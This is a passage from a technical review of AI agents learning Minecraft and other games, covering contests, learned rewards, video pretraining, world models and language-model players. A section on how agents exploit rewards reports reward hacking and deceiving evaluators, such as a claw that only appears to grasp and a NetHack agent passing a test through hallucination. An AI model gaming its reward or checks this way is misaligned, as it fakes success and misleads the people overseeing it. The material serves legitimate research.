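where μ is the average rating and σ the standard deviation. Zero is therefore about average for that year's field, and scores from different years aren't comparable.

Ten teams entered all four tasks of the 2021 BASALT competition. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the top three had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while a simple behavioral cloning policy averaged −0.21. The three might have placed in a different order if the competition had been rerun. No entry made much progress on building a house, and even at finding caves, the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

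The winning team, KAIROS, divided each task into stages and wrote a program to switch between them. The program used an image classifier, which the team trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures, to detect whether the agent was looking at a cave, a mountain or an animal. A cloned policy controlled the agent's walking, and scripts controlled much of the rest of its behaviour. The second team relied on imitation alone. Its network had a memory, which helped the agent stay near the waterfall and end the episode instead of wandering off.

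The third team tried to learn a reward by training a network to predict which of two clips was better. The clips were labeled automatically, with human play always rated above the agent's and later moments above earlier ones. The network predicted these labels with more than 80% accuracy on every task, but training on its reward didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. Apparently, a network can learn to tell human play from a clumsy agent's much more easily than it can learn what makes a good waterfall.

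In 2022 entrants could start from the Video PreTraining model, which could already move around Minecraft, and the organisers released more than 600 hours of recordings. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, with two expert human players included for comparison.

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
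| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloned policy | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp again split each task into walking, searching for a target and acting on it. It used the pretrained model to walk, image detectors to find caves, animals and flat ground, and hard-coded sequences to put up pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent searched the human recordings for the moment most similar to its current situation and copied what the person did next until the two situations diverged. The voggite team improved the cloned policy and added hand-written triggers, such as one that made the agent more likely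 to climb down and look for a view once it had poured the water.

The best agent came closest to the humans on the waterfall task, which had the vaguest goal, and was furthest behind on the pen task, which combined the most parts. The comparison is rough because each task has its own scale, but it suggests that vagueness alone did not make these tasks hard. An agent can imitate how people pursue a vague goal without knowing what makes the result good, but luring two cows through a gate takes skill.

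Two teams followed the spirit of the contest by learning a reward from human preferences. They averaged −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the cloned policy, though both received research prizes. Entrants had at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on one old graphics processor, so this was a poor test of what learned rewards could do with more feedback and training. Milani and colleagues saw the variety of methods as part of the contest's value. Ryu and colleagues returned to the same tasks in 2026 with Mirror.

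### MineCLIP: a reward from video and words

People comment on what they are doing when they post Minecraft videos. Fan and colleagues used this commentary to build MineCLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of video matches a written instruction. It works as follows:

1. The team collected 640,000 pairs of a 16-second clip and the words spoken during it.
2. One network turns the words into a list of numbers, and another does the same for 16 frames of video.
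3. Training makes the two lists similar when the clip and the words belong together, and dissimilar when they don't. If s(v, t) is the similarity of clip v and text t, training minimises −log[exp s(vᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(vᵢ, tⱼ)], where the sum runs over the texts in a batch.
4. An agent then receives an instruction, such as "shear a sheep". As it plays, MineCLIP compares its latest 16 frames with the instruction, and the similarity becomes its reward.

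The third step is self-supervised, and nobody has to write a new reward for a new instruction.

The team tried this on eight tasks whose success a program could check, adding a reward for final success. On average, agents succeeded 37% of the time with MineCLIP, 45% with hand-written rewards, and 7% with the final reward alone. Results varied greatly between tasks. Agents hunting cows succeeded 83.5% of the time with MineCLIP and 48.3% with the hand-written reward, but for shearing sheep the rates were 12.1% and 52.3%. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards, but with eight tasks and three training runs each, this is weak evidence that they work equally well.

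On four creative tasks, MineCLIP was the only reward. Agents succeeded 98% of the time at laying carpet, 92% at digging a hole, 37% at finding a Nether portal and 33% at finding an ocean. But these success rates also relied on MineCLIP to classify the results. Its classifications had agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 200 recordings per task, but this is only partly reassuring because an agent that trains to raise the score may find odd behaviour unlike anything in those recordings. These four goals are also much less vague than making a beautiful waterfall.

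MineCLIP scores only a short stretch of play, so its reward can't reflect whether the agent completed an earlier part of a long plan. It also works only if the view changes as the agent makes progress. When Li and colleagues used it to train agents that began with a cloned policy, success at approaching a tree rose from 2.5% to 65.6%. Success at finding diamond ore underground rose only from 38.9% to 40.5%, and a curiosity bonus had barely helped with that task either.

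### Auto MC-Reward: a reward written as code

In Li and colleagues' system, Auto MC-Reward, the language model GPT-4 writes the reward as a short program. It first acts as designer, reading a description of the task and writing code that can use the distance to visible blocks, changes in the inventory, the agent's health and its past positions. It then acts as critic, checking the code for errors up to three times. After the agent has trained, GPT-4 acts as analyst, reading the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggesting changes.

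GPT-4 chooses only whether to reward or punish, and the system fixes the amounts:

R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 × sgn(dense)

Here "sparse" covers final success or disaster, "dense" covers progress along the way, and sgn is 1, 0 or −1. The reward for a step toward the goal is therefore at most a tenth of the reward for reaching it.

Revising GPT-4's reward design improved the results. With the first design alone, agents found diamond ore 35.1% of the time, less often than the cloned policy they started from. Adding the critic raised this to 40.5%, and the full system reached 45.2%. The analyst's comments led GPT-4 to prevent both of the tricks described earlier. It replaced the reward for movement with one for reaching new places, and it penalised looking up or down. Agents then learned to turn aside from lava and keep digging.

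Li and colleagues then trained agents on four parts of the diamond chain: logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds. In forests, success at the whole chain rose from 28.8% with cloning to 36.5%. On plains, where the cloned policy rarely found a tree, it rose from 0% to 28.1%. These agents also received their coordinates, and the reward code used exact distances from the simulator during training. Every task had a clear test of success, so Auto MC-Reward helps with long goals more than with fuzzy ones.

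### How agents exploit rewards

A proxy is a reward that stands in for what people want, and agents often find ways to increase it without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many from the researchers who saw it.

Even a game's own score can be a poor measure of the intended goal. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there hitting them, crashing and catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters instead of descending. Agents in a StarCraft exercise earned reward for damaging enemies, so they let the enemies' shields recover and then damaged them again.

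In other cases the goal was sound, but the reward function did not check it correctly. The clearest Minecraft example comes from Video PreTraining. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the menu at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. It is useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent that began RL from the full pretrained model learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, which left it without a real table for making a pickaxe. The researchers suspected that this was the main reason its training failed.

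A second agent, which had received extra training on the opening minutes of human games, did not get stuck exploiting the glitch. This may be because it had some skill at the later steps, which gave it a reason to make a real table. Suppose the glitch always earns 1 point, while an attempt to make a real table succeeds half the time, earning 1 point and a chance q of later rewards worth 50 points. The attempt is then worth 0.5 × (1 + 50q) points on average. That is 0.5 points if the agent never gets any further (q = 0), but 1.75 if q is 5%.

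More skilled agents can also find new exploits. With the language-model reward in *Motif*, described earlier, a NetHack agent passed the environment's test for reaching a character called the Oracle in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but it did so without reaching the real Oracle. The agent killed and ate a yellow mold on the first level, which made it hallucinate. Nearby monsters then changed appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, and the test counted this as success. Earlier agents had never found this loophole.

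Human judges can recognize that a boat going in circles is not racing well, which is a real advantage of contests like BASALT. But they can judge only what they see. In one experiment, a person watched clips of a robotic claw and chose those in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues about depth.

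### XLand and AdA

In its 2021 XLand project, DeepMind generated an enormous number of goals that a program could check, rather than finding a reward for each difficult goal. The team hoped that agents would develop general skill by practicing on them.

XLand is a simulated 3D world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects. Each goal consists of predicates, which are statements that are true or false, such as "the agent is holding a purple sphere" or "the black cube is near the black pyramid". A generator joins these with "and" and "or". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow cube, or else to see an opponent and be near a black cube. The agent receives the goal as an input and earns 1 point for every step at which the goal is met. There are about 10^16 possible landscapes and 10^18 possible games, which combine into some 10^34 tasks.

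An agent at the start of training would learn nothing from most of these tasks. Before using a task for training, the system ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a simple control policy. It kept the task only if the agent didn't already do too well, the control did badly, and the agent clearly beat the control. The tasks therefore became harder as the agent improved, so it rarely faced a goal too hard for it to earn any reward.

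DeepMind tested the agents on landscapes and games it had kept out of training, and they managed versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. This was unusually broad transfer, since earlier RL agents had often failed on new levels of a game they had mastered. The project's 2023 successor was AdA, the agent described earlier that improves from one attempt to the next.

Both projects tested transfer only to goals written in the same language of predicates and set in the same kind of world. So the results don't show that either agent could follow an ordinary English request, complete Minecraft's long crafting chain or build something a person would like.

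### Whether simple goals add up

Other results besides XLand support building complex goals out of simple ones. Both BASALT winners broke a vague request into a sequence of ordinary tasks. In the plains setting used by Li and colleagues, teaching an agent to find trees and a few other things raised its success rate at getting diamonds from zero to more than a quarter of attempts. An agent that has already practised thousands of small goals may likewise need only to combine familiar skills in a new way to achieve a new compound goal.

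One argument against this is that errors multiply. A chain of 12 skills that each work 90% of the time succeeds only 28% of the time, and each skill has to leave the agent in a state where the next can start. Goals can also conflict. An agent that knows how to build a fence and how to leave a village alone may still tear up the village's farm if that is the only flat ground for the fence, because practicing each goal separately doesn't teach it which one takes priority.

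Someone also has to choose the simple goals. In the BASALT entries, people chose them for each task. XLand's generator chose them automatically, but only from statements that its designers had made checkable. No combination of "near", "on" and "holding" defines a pleasant view, and a wider range of predicates would require a more complex simulator, with more faults for agents to exploit. There is fairly good evidence that agents can achieve long and compound goals by combining simple ones, provided that each skill is reliable and something determines the order. For fuzzy and open-ended goals, agents also need some knowledge of what people like and tend to do. In these experiments, that knowledge came from human recordings, human commentary or a language model.

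## Prior knowledge from gameplay video

Someone playing Minecraft for the first time already knows that trees provide wood and that a pickaxe breaks rock, but an agent trained from scratch does not. Agents may have struggled more because they didn't know what was worth doing than because their learning algorithms were weak. If so, an ordinary algorithm should get much further when it starts from a policy that has this knowledge.

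Gameplay video is an obvious source of prior knowledge. A video shows which tree a player walks to, what they make first and how they get out of a cave. It doesn't show which keys they pressed, so an agent has to learn the controls some other way.

### Plentiful video, scarce actions

Baker and colleagues searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it was unsuitable because it had a presenter's face or a channel logo on the screen, or came from a different version or mode of the game. They trained a classifier on 8,800 labelled images to remove such footage, which left about 70,000 hours.

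Contractors can supply the missing actions by playing while software records their keys and mouse, but recording as much play as the team had found online would have cost millions of dollars. The team instead recorded 1,962 hours and used them to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action a player took from the frames before and after it.

Inferring which action a player took is easier than choosing an action. A policy estimates π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), so it must predict what the player intends to do next. An inverse dynamics model estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), where T is the end of the clip, so it can also use later frames. If a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player must have pressed the key that opens it, whatever the reason. On recordings not used in training, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly, and its predictions accounted for 97% of the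 variation in mouse movement. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well.

Even 1,962 hours of contractor play was more than necessary. The team trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of it, used each model to label the same set of videos, and cloned a policy from each set of labels. Policies crafted nothing when the inverse dynamics model was trained on less than 10 hours, and they stopped improving at about 100 hours, which cost roughly $2,000 to record.

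### Video PreTraining

With the inferred actions added, Baker and colleagues could use the 70,000 hours of video for ordinary behaviour cloning. They trained a network of 500 million parameters for nine days on 720 graphics processors. It learned to cut down trees, swim, hunt animals, and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself, using the native controls and without any reward.

However, the cloned policy played poorly, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further cloning on recordings of contractors building a simple house, it made 213 times as many crafting tables and made its first wooden and stone tools.

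More video also helped. Policies made crafting tables only if they had learned from more than 5,000 hours of it, and only the policy trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools after further training on the house-building recordings. But that policy's network was also about seven times larger than the others, so the last improvement may not have come from the data alone.

The team then used RL, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They compared several starting points:

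| Policy at the start of RL | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Random network | Almost no reward |
| Cloned from online video | Iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Cloned further on early-game video | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| The same, without a penalty for leaving the cloned policy | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The second agent failed at smelting. One possible reason is the recipe-book glitch described earlier. Another is that the cloned policy almost never smelted iron, even when it had the materials, so RL had no successes to reinforce.

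While the last agent practised collecting logs, it forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, for which it had not yet been rewarded. The penalty preserved these skills by keeping an agent's behaviour close to the cloned policy's.

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes. Human contractors trying to make a diamond pickaxe made an iron one in 57% of theirs, found diamonds in 15%, and made the diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent did at least as well as the contractors at each step up to finding diamonds, but was much worse at making the diamond pickaxe.

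This experiment is strong evidence for the missing-knowledge hypothesis, because the random network and the pretrained ones had the same controls and rewards. But practice also mattered a lot. RL took 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or about 25 years of play, to turn a policy that rarely made a crafting table into one that often found diamonds. Pretraining on video made the early steps likely enough for RL to improve them.

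### Dreamer 4

Baker and colleagues used video to teach an agent what people do. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues also used it to teach a world model what happens as a result. They had 2,541 hours of the contractors' recordings, including actions, and the agent never practised in the real game. Training had three phases:

1. A network learned to compress the video and predict the next frames from earlier frames and actions.
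2. The team added outputs for actions and rewards. These learned from recordings of 20 tasks, such as mining iron, with a reward whenever the recording's event log showed that the player had succeeded.
3. The agent practised by RL inside the world model, starting from situations in the recordings. The model generated the frames, and the learned reward scored the results.

In the third phase, the system divides the simulated moments into those that turned out better than expected and those that turned out worse. It then minimises

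½ × mean₋[ln π(a | s)] − ½ × mean₊[ln π(a | s)] + 0.3 × D

where mean₊ is the average over the better moments, mean₋ is the average over the worse ones, and D measures how far the policy has moved from the cloned one. This makes successful actions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely, while keeping the agent close to human play.

To check the world model, a person tried to do 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed by themselves. Such errors could mislead an agent learning to craft inside the model.

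Practice inside the world model helped most with the later steps. Hafner and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, to copy the contractors' play. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes and never found a diamond, while Dreamer 4 made the pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Even without RL, a policy that started from the world model's network and learned by imitation did better than the Gemma policy. Learning to predict Minecraft video apparently provided more useful knowledge for playing than general training on images and text.

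The team also compared Dreamer 4 with Baker and colleagues' agent as it was before RL, when it made sticks in 53% of episodes and got little further. The team says Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data, but this counts all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues found. They kept only 70,000 hours, which is about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. Dreamer 4 was also told which task to do next, whereas the earlier agent had no way to receive instructions.

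Hafner and colleagues also tested how many recorded actions the world model needs. Given all the video but only 100 hours of actions, the model achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having every action, on two measures of image accuracy. When they provided actions only for the game's ordinary world, the model could still predict much of what actions would do in the Nether and the End, which it had seen only in video. These tests measured only prediction, however, and the agent that found diamonds learned from the full set of actions.

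### How Mirror learns the controls

Mirror, the 2026 system by Ryu and colleagues, reverses Dreamer 4's order by predicting the next frame before the action. Both approaches describe the same joint probability:

p(frame, action | past, task)
= p(frame | past, action) × π(action | past, task) (Dreamer 4)
= p(frame | past, task) × p(action | past, frame) (Mirror)

Both parts of Dreamer 4 involve actions, so both need recordings that include actions. Mirror's first part, the video planner, needs only video. Its second part, the video-to-action model, is a kind of inverse dynamics model. It doesn't depend on the task, so it can learn from anything the agent does.

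The planner is a 14-billion-parameter video model from the company NVIDIA, which Ryu and colleagues trained further on 2,946 hours of the contractors' video. The agent then learns the controls in a loop:

1. The planner looks at the last eight seconds of play and generates 1.6 seconds of video showing what should happen next.
2. The video-to-action model predicts the keys and mouse movements that would produce those frames. At times, the system adds random variation.
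3. The agent carries out the actions, and the game shows what they really do.
4. The system stores the real frames with the actions and trains the video-to-action model to infer one from the other.
5. The planner makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up.

The fourth step makes failed attempts useful. If the plan shows the agent breaking a log but the agent turns left instead, the attempt is still a correct example of how to turn left.

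The planner also reduces how much the agent has to explore. An agent that can reach a tree but doesn't know how to break a log stays there while the planner keeps proposing the same next event. Random variation in the agent's actions eventually produces the right one, and the model learns it. Without that variation, the model would train on its own repeated guesses and could settle on a single action. As in the 20-decision task with milestones, the agent has to discover only a short sequence at a time.

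### Mirror on the BASALT tasks

Ryu and colleagues trained the planner further on videos of people doing each of the BASALT contest's tasks. The video-to-action model learned from five hours of practice. The table compares its success rates with those of earlier agents, including GoUp, the contest winner that relied on scripts.

| Task | Mirror | Mirror with recorded actions | Cloned policy | UniTeam | GoUp | People |
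|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 27% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| Village house | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Recorded human actions improved the results only slightly, so Mirror learned these tasks mostly by practising. But each system played only 11 worlds, so Mirror's 36% success rate on the waterfall task represents four successes.

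These rates also measure something simpler than the original contest did. A waterfall counted if the agent placed the water and had it in view at the end, whether or not it was beautiful. The planner may have learned something about attractive views from the videos, but this test doesn't measure that. Mirror failed completely at the pen and the house, for which GoUp used fixed building sequences.

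### Diamonds and the hand-written planner

Ryu and colleagues ran two versions of Mirror on the diamond task. One learned from about 3,000 hours of recorded human play to convert video into actions, and did not practise in the game. It found a diamond in 5.5% of episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. Each system succeeded in only seven episodes, out of 128 for Mirror and 1,000 for Dreamer 4, so the plausible ranges are roughly 2% to 11% and 0.3% to 1.4%. Mirror was very probably better, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

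Ryu and colleagues attribute the result to how they divided the problem. They may be right, but Mirror also had a much larger model, already trained on other video, and its own method for choosing sub-goals. Nobody has compared the two approaches using the same model and the same method for choosing sub-goals.

The other version, the self-taught one described earlier, got as far as the iron pickaxe but still benefited from some human records. The contractors' logs helped the team restore the mouse pointer, which was missing from menus in the videos, and identify when a player completed each sub-goal, so that the planner could learn from the right clips. The video-to-action model also began with a pretrained network for processing images, although it had to learn the actions from scratch.

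In both versions, the hand-written program chooses among 16 sub-goals. It works backward from the diamond through the recipes until it finds the first item the agent lacks. It also makes the agent collect spare wood before going underground and pick up its crafting table after use. The program reads the agent's inventory and health, and checks whether a menu is open. When the agent gets hurt, the program temporarily reduces the sub-goal's influence so that the planner can imitate how people fight or run away.

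Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that Mirror couldn't manage the hour-long diamond task without this program. Dreamer 4 also followed a fixed order of tasks. These agents therefore learned from video what to do over seconds or minutes, but relied on people to order the steps over the course of an hour. Baker and colleagues' best agent chose its own next step. Rewards for the items guided it during training.

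Mirror did learn to find diamonds after about 80 hours in the earlier test, which replaced its video model with an expert agent. Baker and colleagues had produced that expert by training the early-game policy further with RL. Mirror received the frames the expert produced but not its actions.

Ryu and colleagues conclude that the video planner is now the main limitation. The result supports this, but learning to find diamonds took more than the 80 hours, because the expert had already needed human video, rewards and years of simulated play. The expert also showed exactly what the game would look like, starting from the agent's current position, which no generated video can do reliably.

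### Comparing the success rates

These agents and DreamerV3 all looked for diamonds, but under very different conditions:

| Agent | Human recordings | Practice in the game | Episode | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining with RL | 1,962 hours with actions; 70,000 hours of video | About 217,000 hours | 10 minutes | Almost 20% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours with actions | None | 60 minutes | 0.7% |
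| Mirror, recorded actions | About 3,000 hours with actions | None | 60 minutes | 5.5% |
| Mirror, own practice | 2,946 hours of video | 140 hours | 60 minutes | 0% |
| DreamerV3 | None | 1,400 hours | 30 minutes, or until death | Under 0.05% |

DreamerV3 also had easier controls than the other four, so its lower rate doesn't show that its algorithm was worse or that the others explored better.

Ryu and colleagues removed one difference by cutting off Mirror's episodes at 30 minutes or the first death. Its success rate for the iron pickaxe fell from 15.6% to 8.6%. DreamerV3 reached 1.7% after the same amount of practice, which was only a tenth of its normal training. But DreamerV3 had a higher success rate for collecting cobblestone, at 67.4% compared with Mirror's 57.0%.

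### Agents trained on many games

All these agents learned from Minecraft, so some of what they learned might work only there. Researchers can use agents that play several games from the screen to test whether knowledge from one world helps in another.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 starts with a small version of the company's Gemini model, which learned from text and images. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained it on recordings of people playing in ten environments, seven of them commercial games, and on written reasoning generated by a larger Gemini model. The team then used RL to train it on tasks whose success a program could check. The agent uses a keyboard and mouse and receives no hidden information about the game. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it completed 65% of tasks in the environments it had trained in, compared with 31% for its predecessor, SIMA 1, and 71% for people.

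A model can know a great deal about games and still play them badly with a keyboard and mouse. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model succeeded 3.2% of the time on the automatically scored tasks in the ten environments, and a larger one 7.0%, even though the team tried to improve the models' instructions.

The team kept Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, out of training. SIMA 2 had at least some success on 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, including harvesting coal and fighting zombies, while SIMA 1 succeeded on two. Gemini's training data probably included a lot of text about Minecraft, so only playing the game was new to it. ASKA came out in 2024, which makes it a better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game.

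For comparison, the team recruited people who had played video games but not Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, these players completed about 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team think their agent's first performance approaches that of new human players, but warn against reading much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent explored poorly. People also improved so quickly that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks.

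SIMA 2 could improve too, but it needed repeated rounds of practice and training. In ASKA, one Gemini model suggested tasks and another watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. At first the agent scored above 50, the threshold for success, on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it passed all of them, with a higher average score than experienced players. The same model supplied both these scores and the training reward, so some of the improvement may come from the agent learning to match that model's scoring. A version trained on a wider range of tasks could also build a shelter within an hour when a person told it what to do, which is evidence of progress that depends less on the model's scores.

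ByteDance's Lumine learned from fewer recordings and carried out longer missions. *Lumine* (2025) describes three stages of training: 1,731 hours of people playing the role-playing game Genshin Impact, 200 hours paired with instructions, and 15 hours with written reasoning. The agent finished a five-hour storyline about as efficiently as people. Without further training, it then completed a 100-minute mission in a second game and a five-hour mission in a third.

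Five hours is far longer than people need to find a diamond in Minecraft, so length alone doesn't stop an agent trained this way. But a storyline gives the player one objective after another, as Mirror's hand-written program does. The first set of recordings also included most of the Genshin storyline, so the two new games are stronger evidence of transfer, though they belong to the same broad genre.

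Other projects have used more data. *NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, with the actions extracted automatically. In games it had not seen, this training raised success rates by up to 52% relative to training from scratch, which would take a 20% success rate to about 30%. *Game-TARS* (2025), also from ByteDance, describes an agent trained on more than 500 billion tokens of gameplay and other data. Its developers claim twice the best previous success rate on Minecraft tasks and nearly human-level results in unfamiliar browser games. According to Ryu and colleagues, the Minecraft agent Pan-4B learned from 500,000 hours of internet video, then from 2,000 hours with recorded actions.

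### Control and recovery from mistakes

Once an agent has a source of plans, it seems to need little data to learn what the controls do. About 100 hours of recorded actions were enough to train Baker and colleagues' inverse dynamics model and for Dreamer 4 to learn much of its action prediction. Ryu and colleagues also gave their planner short written instructions, such as chopping down a tree, in two unfamiliar worlds. With a video-to-action model trained on random play, Mirror succeeded 42% of the time. Its success rate rose to 64% with a model trained by following plans, close to the 71% with human actions. The model trained on random play never chopped down a tree, which requires holding the attack for several seconds.

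Precise control is harder. SIMA 2 had particular trouble with combat, where a target such as a deer can run away while the agent lines up its attack. Mirror can't learn some actions from video alone, such as clicking on an empty space, because they leave no visible trace. Ryu and colleagues expect that a small amount of recorded action data would solve this.

Agents may need a different kind of data to learn how to recover from mistakes. A half-trained agent gets into situations that competent players usually avoid, so recordings contain few examples of how to get out of them. The clips used to train Mirror's planner for the diamond task included 153 hours of people collecting cobblestone but only 9.5 hours of people going after diamonds. Ryu and colleagues give this as one reason the self-trained agent stopped at the iron pickaxe. The agent also died within the first 30 minutes in 48 of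 its 128 episodes.

A longer memory can help. In one test, Mirror had to escape from a lake of lava and returned to the same place whenever it died. It escaped only 3% of the time when its memory was erased after each death, but more often when it could see its earlier attempts. With those attempts in memory, the planner favoured particular directions instead of trying all of them about equally. Baker and colleagues' cloned policy did not benefit comparably from keeping its memory between deaths.

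Memory and long plans also remain difficult for other agents. To react quickly, SIMA 2 can keep only a short history, and its developers say it still struggles with very long tasks. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) listed memory, long-term planning and learning new skills without losing old ones among its research challenges.

Developers can also deliberately add examples of recovering from mistakes. In robot simulations and Atari games, Ryu and colleagues first trained their planner only on expert agents, which made too few mistakes to teach it how to recover. They then let Mirror play, had an expert take over from some of the positions Mirror reached, and trained the planner on what the expert did next. Human gameplay already contains some mistakes and recoveries, but people seldom make the same mistakes as an agent that is still learning what each key does.

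## Language models as players

Dreamer 4 and Mirror learned from video what to do over seconds or minutes, but people had to supply the order of the steps. A language model can often supply that order, because its training text includes a lot about how to play popular games. But it may take several seconds to answer, while Minecraft needs an action 20 times a second. Most language-model players therefore use other software to control movement.

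### From text to action

Developers call the software that connects a language model to a game a harness. In its basic form, play is a loop:

1. The harness describes the situation in text, including the goal, the player's position, health and inventory, and what is nearby.
2. The model writes a plan and then a short program, such as one that walks to the nearest iron ore and mines it.
3. A game library runs the program.
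4. The harness returns the result as text, such as a new inventory or an error message, and the model writes the next program.

The model's parameters don't change while it plays. It can use what it learns from the game only if that information is still in its context, which is the text it can process at once, or in a file it can open later.

Checking each step and retrying failures makes long chains more reliable. Suppose a task has 12 steps and a program for any one step works 60% of the time. Without retries, the chain succeeds with probability 0.6¹², or about 0.2%. If the agent notices each failure and makes up to four attempts at each step, a step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%, and the whole chain succeeds 73% of the time. This assumes that a failed attempt leaves the agent no worse off and that the next one is just as likely to work. These assumptions can fail in Minecraft,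 where the player may lose tools in lava during a failed attempt.

### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied this loop to Minecraft using GPT-4 and the Mineflayer library. GPT-4 proposed each new task based on the agent's situation and its past successes and failures. It chose tasks that were not too hard, with the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. This encouraged exploration, as a novelty bonus does, but GPT-4 could also favor discoveries that were likely to be useful.

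For each task, GPT-4 had up to four rounds to write a working program. Between rounds it received errors from the code and messages from the game, such as a note that it needed two more planks. In one case it tried to make an "acacia axe", got an error because no such item exists, and changed the program to make a wooden axe. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete and suggested corrections, so nobody had to write a success test for each new task.

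When a program worked, Voyager saved it in a skill library with a description. For each new task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs, which new code could call. Saved programs don't change when the agent learns something else, so skills stored this way avoid the forgetting that affected neural networks in NetHack.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items. It made iron tools in all three of its runs, after 21 rounds on average, and a diamond tool in one. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that used the same model without Voyager's additions, took 135 rounds to make iron tools and never made a diamond one. Voyager without its library took 29 rounds to make iron tools and also made no diamond tool, but each version had three runs, so the diamond results differ by only one run.

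The library helped more clearly when Voyager started again in a new world with an empty inventory and a specific goal. With the library, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average. Without it, Voyager succeeded in two of three attempts and took 36 rounds.

Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen, because Mineflayer handled Voyager's perception and movement. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, more bluntly grouped GPT-4 agents with DreamerV3 as systems that arguably made the problem easier. It said the GPT-4 agents did this by greatly simplifying the action space.

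### Planners with learned controllers

Another design uses the language model only for planning and trains a neural network, the controller, to make the movements. In *Decoupling Planning and Control*, Tang and colleagues trained a DreamerV3-style controller to follow written instructions, using a form of hindsight relabelling. As the controller practised, GPT-4o wrote instructions describing what it had done in stretches of play up to 20 steps long. The controller then learned to repeat those actions when given the matching instruction, while also learning from the game's reward.

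The controller also learned to signal when it had finished an instruction. During play, the planner worked on the next instruction in the background, so the controller could keep acting.

| Agent | Minecraft diamond task | Crafter | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with controller | 11.7 | 14.1 | 891 |
| Controller alone | 8.2 | 12.6 | 809 |
| GPT-4o alone | 10.4 | 8.7 | 670 |

GPT-4o and the controller together beat either one alone. GPT-4o alone beat the controller alone in Minecraft, where knowing recipes is valuable, but lost to it in the other two games. The Minecraft scores rank the designs but don't show what share of attempts found a diamond.

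The controller needed meaningful instructions. With a different planner, a controller trained on GPT-4o's descriptions scored 11.1. One trained on random strings scored 8.3, barely above the 8.2 for one trained without instructions. Each environment also needed its own controller, and in early experiments a shared one scored about 10% lower in Minecraft.

Cheng and Chen (2026), in *WISE*, argue that the controller often holds such systems back, and they try to improve it with a better memory. Their agent receives a list of subtasks and uses existing networks descended from Video PreTraining to move and act. GPT-4o studies selected frames in the background and records what each object is good for, such as that a cow provides beef, along with where the agent saw it. The agent then gives every remaining subtask a priority:

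priority = 0.3 × U + 0.5 × A + 0.2 × (1 − N)

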